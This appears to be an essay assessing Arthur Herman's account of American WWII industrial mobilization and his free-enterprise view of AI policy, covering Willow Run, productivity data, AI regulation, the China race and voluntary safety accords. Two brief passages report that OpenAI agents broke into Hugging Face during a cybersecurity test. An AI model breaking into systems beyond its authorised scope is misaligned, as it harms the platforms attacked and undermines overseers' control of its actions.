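Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, is evidence for both sides. In December 1940 the government asked Ford to build 1,200 B-24 bombers, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. Charles Sorensen, the Ford executive in charge, proposed to mass-produce them and boasted that the plant would finish one every hour. Construction began on April 18, 1941, on farmland that belonged to Henry Ford. The company then sold the factory to the government and leased it back. Detroit Historical Society's *Willow Run* puts the government's contribution at $200 million.

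For two years the Willow Run plant was a disappointment, and critics called it "Will it Run". *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history from The Henry Ford, the museum Henry Ford founded, emphasizes the government's constant design changes, each of which required expensive work on the assembly line. When Ford executives explained this to Senator Truman during one of his committee's inspections, he told them he wanted finished bombers.

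The Detroit Historical Society gives Ford more of the blame. The company had trouble adapting car assembly to aircraft, and its steel dies, the heavy forms that shaped the metal parts, made design changes harder. The museum defends the dies as more precise and longer-lasting than the soft metal ones aircraft companies preferred. Both accounts could be right, since steel dies are a much better choice once a design has stopped changing.

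In April 1944, three years after construction began, workers finished 453 bombers in 468 working hours, fulfilling Sorensen's promise. By September Ford was planning to build 650 a month, but the government cut its order drastically because the war was shifting toward Japan and the military needed the more advanced B-29. Willow Run produced 8,685 B-24s in total, including 1,893 that other companies in Texas and Oklahoma assembled from its kits.

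Herman can fairly credit business with the idea and the execution, because no official could have designed that assembly line, but Wilson's side can credit government with the order, the money and the risk. If the war had ended in 1942, taxpayers would have owned an enormous factory with nothing to build. The timing fits Herman's account less well. Willow Run took three years to reach its target rate, twice the eighteen months Knudsen had asked for to get the country producing, even though the world's most famous mass producer was in charge and the government was paying.

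### Did the war make industry more productive?

Willow Run's workers became extremely good at building B-24s just as the government stopped wanting so many. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, similarly argues that factories across American manufacturing learned a great deal during the war, but mostly about products they soon stopped making.

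Field, an economic historian, measures total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital together. He calculates its growth like this:

productivity growth = output growth − (0.7 × labor growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

Manufacturing capital, including the government's plants, grew by 6.75 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, which alone should have raised output by about 2 percent a year. But output grew too slowly to maintain productivity, which fell by 1.4 percent a year after rising by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) puts the fall at 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945. He blames sudden changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and production that kept stopping and starting.

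This seems to contradict the falling man-hours at Boeing and Republic. Field reconciles the two with a simplified example of a country that makes only bombers. It builds B-24s, and costs fall as workers gain experience. Then it switches to the B-29, which cost about three times as much on average, and costs jump before falling again. Costs would have been falling on almost any day of the war, but productivity could still have been lower at the end than at the beginning.

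Measuring wartime output requires deciding how many B-24s one B-29 was worth. The B-29 flew farther and carried more, but only the government bought it, so there was no market price to use for the comparison. Commerce Department statisticians assumed during the war that munitions prices were flat. The yearly wartime figures are therefore shaky, and Field relies more on comparing 1941 with 1948, when most output was civilian. The economist Robert Gordon is still skeptical of the whole argument.

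The 1948 figure also has a weakness. Field adds 32 percent to that year's private capital stock to account for government-owned plant, some of which may have been nearly useless in peacetime. Leaving government plant out of both years would make the decline much smaller, about half a percent a year using his own weights, but that would still hardly be evidence of a productivity miracle.

Herman suggested in 2019 that organizing for war had left the American economy stronger than ever, with new tools such as synthetic rubber, jet propulsion and nuclear power. Field's findings weaken this side claim the most. Field thinks most of the foundations of the postwar boom already existed in 1941. Rockoff largely agrees, though he counts atomic energy as an important exception and suspects that winning made engineers and managers more confident, an effect that is hard to measure.

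Herman's main claim is about volume and speed, and a country can produce a very large number of weapons inefficiently. Rockoff attributes the output to hard work and a lot of money. The United States also started with many idle workers, and unemployment fell from 10.9 percent in May 1940 to 1.5 percent in August 1945. This slack, for which neither business nor government planners can take much credit, helps explain why real consumer spending was higher in every year of the war than in 1940.

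### The World War I comparison

Herman also argues from the failure of central control in World War I. According to Audioboom's *Lessons from WWII*, a summary of one of his radio interviews, Roosevelt and Knudsen had learned from that disaster and let companies work out their own production methods. The notes for a May 2026 episode of The John Batchelor Show describe President Woodrow Wilson as trying to nationalize the economy and spending vast sums "without producing a single airplane or ship", though the wording may be the program's rather than Herman's.

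The claim is false as written. American factories built thousands of military aircraft before the armistice, including trainers and the DH-4, a British-designed bomber that flew in France with American engines. Shipyards launched dozens of ships on July 4, 1918 alone. The government took over the railroads, but most factories stayed in private hands.

The claim is exaggerated, but the complaint behind it is reasonable. Much of the equipment arrived late, and Hog Island, the giant government-financed shipyard near Philadelphia, delivered its first ship only after the fighting stopped. A speaker in the US Army War College's *On Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning* calls the mobilization chaotic but ultimately successful, which seems fair.

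Even so, central command is a doubtful explanation for the chaos in World War I production. Herman credits Bernard Baruch with rescuing that production, but Baruch did it as head of the War Industries Board, a central agency that set priorities among orders. The United States also fought for only nineteen months, about as long as Knudsen had between taking the job and Pearl Harbor. By December 1941, according to Field, American industry had completed one in twelve of the aircraft it would build by 1945. If World War II had ended for the United States that month, its mobilization might look like a failure too. An early start probably explains more of the difference between the wars than private management does. Britain and France had helped by ordering American aircraft and paying for new plants.

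### How much of Herman's history survives

Knudsen's eighteen months matter a great deal to Herman because they were the most voluntary part of the mobilization. But Field estimates that barely 5 percent of American defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by Pearl Harbor. The country made most of its weapons under the War Production Board. Roosevelt also thought the system he was handing to the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, didn't work. According to American Heritage, he told Nelson he was "tired of the way this production thing has been muddled".

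Herman reasonably replies that factories and machine tools have to come before weapons, so a count of finished aircraft in 1941 understates what Knudsen did. The jump in aircraft production in 1942 would have been impossible without the earlier work. But that work included the Defense Plant Corporation, so public ownership of war plants began in the same period that Herman presents as the triumph of private enterprise.

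Herman's account of how companies made the weapons is convincing. Their engineers and managers solved the production problems, and it was sensible to recruit an experienced manufacturer to find the right firms. He is much less convincing when he says that companies decided what to make, because after Pearl Harbor a manufacturer needed the War Production Board's approval to get scarce materials. Besides setting a goal and paying the bills, the government owned many of the factories and would have been left with them if the orders had stopped.

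## Does the comparison hold for AI and its regulation?

Herman's history gives good reasons to trust companies to work out how to make things. On AI he goes further and trusts them with the dangers of what they make. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, he complained in Tablet's *How to Win the AI War* that Washington was asking how to reduce the risks of a commercial technology when it should have been asking how to stay ahead of China. He wanted a strategy that "uses public power to unleash the private sector". The government would fund research, and companies would keep developing the technology they already had.

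Herman opposed a proposed six-month moratorium on AI research and any new agency that would decide which uses of AI to allow. He argued that a moratorium would help Beijing because China would ignore it. He cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had written about his fears for the future of AI but opposed the pause for the same reason. Against the agency, Herman wrote that top-down regulatory control was "precisely the path" China had taken. He also distrusted companies that asked for rules. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did so at a Senate hearing, Herman concluded that Altman expected to shape the rules in his company's favor.

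The comparison with China is the weakest part of Herman's argument. China's government directs research and, through military-civil fusion, gives its army access to the results. An American agency that tested models for dangerous abilities would do neither. Herman wrote in the same article that a bad actor was more likely to use AI to deceive the public than Washington was to impose a Chinese-style monopoly. He also doesn't oppose every rule. In *Don't Let China Determine the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that America should set AI's guardrails before China does, though he did not say what they should be.

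### What Herman thinks machines cannot do

Herman is relaxed about risk partly because he thinks AI has permanent limits. In Tablet he called the idea of machines replacing humanity a fantasy left over from the Terminator films. He wrote that machine learning finds patterns in past data and predicts that they will recur. He relied on Erik Larson, an AI scientist who argued in a 2021 book that analyzing data cannot produce knowledge of causes. Herman concluded that a program's inferiority to people in thinking, imagining and creating "remains permanent".

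Later events have undercut this premise. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That July, hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, as METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August investigation. A defender of Larson could say that mathematics requires no knowledge of causes, but the break-in is harder to explain away, because an attacker has to work out what each action will do. Neither event means that machines are about to take over, but Herman can no longer dismiss that possibility on the grounds that AI will always think worse than people.

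His view of jobs depends on the same premise. Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could replace 300 million jobs in the United States and Europe. Herman answered that AI only makes predictions and leaves judgment to people, so it would take over tedious work and create jobs with more responsibility. He cited a University of Warwick study that found more jobs created than lost. This forecast has held up better so far. The World Economic Forum had predicted 85 million lost jobs by 2025, and that year passed without mass unemployment. His argument for the forecast is weaker, though, because companies now sell AI agents that act as well as predict.

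Herman admits that AI has "unknown risks", and he worries about fake videos, which he would fight by speeding up the AI that can detect them. In his 2024 Commentary article, he also reported, without dismissing it as fantasy, a fear among some people in Chinese military circles that using AI in nuclear strategy could start a confrontation faster than humans could stop it.

### Knudsen's problem and today's

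Knudsen's first difficulty in 1940 was getting companies to take war orders, since only two had answered the Army's 186 requests for proposals. AI companies don't need to be persuaded to invest. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of GDP. Washington has helped a little by exempting AI hardware from President Trump's tariffs, which is worth tens of billions of dollars according to The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026). But in World War II the federal government supplied more than two-thirds of the investment in war industries, and nothing like that has been necessary for AI.

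This is good evidence for Herman's faith in private initiative, but in his model government's two main jobs are to set goals and provide money. AI companies have done both for themselves, so Washington has less say over what they build.

The products differ too. Herman describes Knudsen's task as supplying a modern air force, a two-ocean navy and fleets of transport ships. The orders were enormous, but they were for familiar kinds of things, and an inspector could check a finished tank against its specification. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. AI agents can also act without orders, as they did when they attacked Hugging Face, a risk that even a badly built B-24 from Ford's Willow Run plant did not pose.

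A third difference is that a late start may be impossible to make up in AI. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defense company Anduril, who argues that the AI race is more dangerous than the Cold War. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could build more. With AI, Brose argues, the leader uses each generation of models to build a better one, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. Thiessen offers this as a reason to keep going at full speed. If Brose is right, however, his argument also weakens the wartime analogy, because the United States started late in 1940 and won by outproducing the countries that had started earlier.

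### What government can still supply

The closest equivalent to Knudsen's machine tools is electricity. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors modeled a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening it a year late costs roughly $550 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubles and $338 million if the project loses typical state tax incentives. Companies can pay for power, but they can't make a utility connect them to the grid or an official approve a site. A typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, and a German one takes 42. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors therefore advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections and not to spend public money on such a profitable industry.

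Herman would presumably like that advice, since he also wants to remove obstacles for industry. But following it requires a capable government, because someone has to plan transmission lines and decide who connects first.

Government can also be a demanding customer. During the war, the armed services told manufacturers what was wrong with their planes, and they could do the same for AI. Companies have less reason to pay for security and safety when other people would suffer most of the harm, so government can also set standards for both. Even the Trump administration's plan to win the AI race, which aims to remove regulations, assigns some of this work to government. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary of that plan, lists cybersecurity, model evaluations and national security assessments alongside new infrastructure and procurement guidelines.

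### Binding rules and a slower pace

People who want binding rules argue that the competition Herman admires gives even careful companies a reason to hurry, because a company that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that without such a rule, the only limits on the race between companies and the race between superpowers are "financial and physical". Advocates of a slower pace add that developers cannot yet predict how their systems will behave, and that testers need time most of all. The Nation (2025) used the wartime comparison to make a similar point against Trump's AI plan, calling it an "Oppenheimer moment", a decision to release a dangerous technology before adopting safeguards.

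Some on the right share this view. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, calls for targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous*. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026), from Herman's own institute, calls the collapse of the old division between "accelerationists" and "doomers" overdue.

Herman argued in 2023, and again in 2024, that a pause would give China an advantage. In the 2023 article, he also argued that companies like Altman's would shape regulation to suit themselves. The point about China is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but much weaker against a few weeks of required testing, which an American lead measured in months could absorb. The worry about companies shaping the rules is also reasonable, and others share it. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's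 Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, accuses Anthropic's chief executive of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. This worry supports writing rules that small companies can follow or are exempt from. Plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation, as Fortune points out in its headline.

Herman has recently made an argument that could serve as another reply, though he has not made it about AI. In The Atlas Society's *The "Founder" Spirit that Fuels, with Arthur Herman* (2026), a July interview, he said that people with a stake in existing institutions frighten the public by calling bold founders dangerous. This explains the hostility to Cornelius Vanderbilt, his interviewer's example, better than it explains worries about AI, because Altman and Amodei are founders and have issued some of the best-known warnings themselves.

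Herman thinks the deeper problem is a lack of confidence, and he called the American debate a "failure of nerve". American attitudes to AI do mostly range from ambivalence to horror, according to *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026). A Stanford survey found that 84 percent of people in China were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Herman would answer the fear with ambition. But people may fear AI because they doubt that anyone is checking it, in which case rules would probably help more than appeals to ambition.

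### A larger state role

Other writers think Herman's model gives government too small a role. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes growing calls for a centralized national effort modeled on the atomic bomb program. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended such an effort in November 2024.

Benson Pham, a student writing in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, develops a milder version in more detail. He argues that no company can arrange transmission lines, nuclear licenses and grid connections across many jurisdictions, and that none has enough reason to pay for shared work such as safety evaluations. He proposes a National AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks). Companies would match federal money and hold most of the board seats. The consortium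 could not develop its own commercial AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

Pham names the War Production Board as a model, but his consortium would have none of the board's power to allocate scarce materials. It looks much more like SEMATECH, the 1980s chip partnership that Herman praised. Herman could accept most of the plan. He objected in Tablet to building AI models to "government-dictated requirements", which Pham doesn't propose. Asked in the Atlas Society interview how tariffs and industrial policy fit with free enterprise, Herman called it a difficult question and suggested judging a policy by whether it helps entrepreneurial energy flow. A faster grid connection would easily pass that test, but a state-run laboratory that absorbed the leading companies would not.

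Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, argue that the atomic bomb came more from decades of publicly funded basic science, and from an openness that attracted scientists away from Nazi Germany, than from three years of frantic work. This challenges Herman's claim that innovation follows productivity. Their argument also fits the history of AI, which by Herman's own account began in the United States in the 1950s, long before an industry existed to produce it.

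In *Trump's New War Production Board?*, Hanson compares the technology executives at Trump's White House to the businessmen Roosevelt recruited. World War II was large enough to supply a precedent for almost any policy, so a wartime analogy alone shows very little about what to do with AI.

### Is there a race, and who is ahead?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes an assumption behind all of these plans, that the United States and China are racing for the same thing. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions AGI. Its government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need. American companies have found the idea of a race useful. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would "let China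 take the lead on AI". In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later decided the claim was a sales pitch. The article also warns that talk of a race discourages cooperation on safety and could start a real one.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, so it has a point of view too. The evidence about China's aims is mixed. The country's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and Pham cites a Beijing institute devoted to it.

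Herman could reply that China can be dangerous without wanting AGI. Most of his evidence concerns drone swarms, surveillance cameras and the persecution of the Uighurs. This is a good account of the threat, but it gives much weaker support to his case against regulation, because facial recognition in Xinjiang is little reason to let an American company skip testing its most powerful model.

American AI models are clearly ahead of Chinese ones. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang estimated that American labs lead by six to nine months and that America has about seven times as much computing capacity. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, and it has 39 nuclear plants under construction while America has none. He changed his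 mind partly because America's lead in computing power keeps widening.

Export controls on chips are a large part of the reason. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Herman supported a strict embargo on chipmaking equipment, so this counts in his favor. But the controls, which have probably done more than any other policy to protect the American lead, restrict the private sector instead of unleashing it. They forbid American companies to make profitable sales, and Nvidia, which would rather sell to the world, called them misguided.

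Private companies' choices are also helping Chinese models spread. These models are often open-weight, so anyone can download and adapt them. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting them because they were cheap, easy to customize and good. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs' examples included Airbnb and DoorDash. The chairs consider this adoption a security risk, even though the companies are doing what businesses should do in a free market.

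Freedom Frequency also offers Herman some support. Wang writes that the heads of Chinese labs cannot forget how Beijing humbled the entrepreneur Jack Ma, and that Beijing restricts their purchases of Nvidia chips to promote domestic ones. This state direction has made a chip shortage worse.

### Two tests of voluntary partnership

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This is close to what Herman means by oversight without oversteering. It is weaker than the wartime version because the companies will hire their own auditors, whereas the Truman Committee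 did not work for the contractors it investigated. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may at first have little to check against.

Congress has tougher proposals, but none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The accord's great advantage is speed, since most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months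 to come into force.

However, a law would be harder to change on a whim. *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026) describes an administration that proposed penalizing states with AI safety rules, then suggested federal vetting of new models, then quickly backed away. Companies need to know what Washington will want next year, as they did under Knudsen's contracts.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a more worrying test of the comparison. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told the writer Yascha Mounk that the Pentagon and Anthropic had signed a contract in June 2024 to use Claude for classified work, including intelligence analysis and combat operations. In early 2026, talks over the terms of military use broke down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the contract and said he would also label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar military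 contractors and subcontractors from using its technology in their military work. The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* notes that the government had used the label against foreign companies such as Huawei, but never against an American one.

Ending the contract was an ordinary commercial decision, since a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere. But the label was a punishment for a company that had refused a condition, which Knudsen's system allowed companies to do. The government does not seem to have had a settled view that the product was dangerous, since, according to Liccardo, the National Security Agency was installing Anthropic's model on its classified networks while the Pentagon was removing it.

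Herman's principles could support either side. He praises voluntary participation in his history of the war, which would put him on Anthropic's side. But in 2024 he complained that American companies could veto military projects, and Hegseth's action is one way to take that veto away. In a June post that the radio station WCBM reproduced, Schiff proposed a third approach, a bill to protect Americans from unlawful surveillance by military AI and to reserve certain final decisions for humans. Congress would then set some of the limits for every supplier, so the Pentagon would not have to negotiate them company by company.
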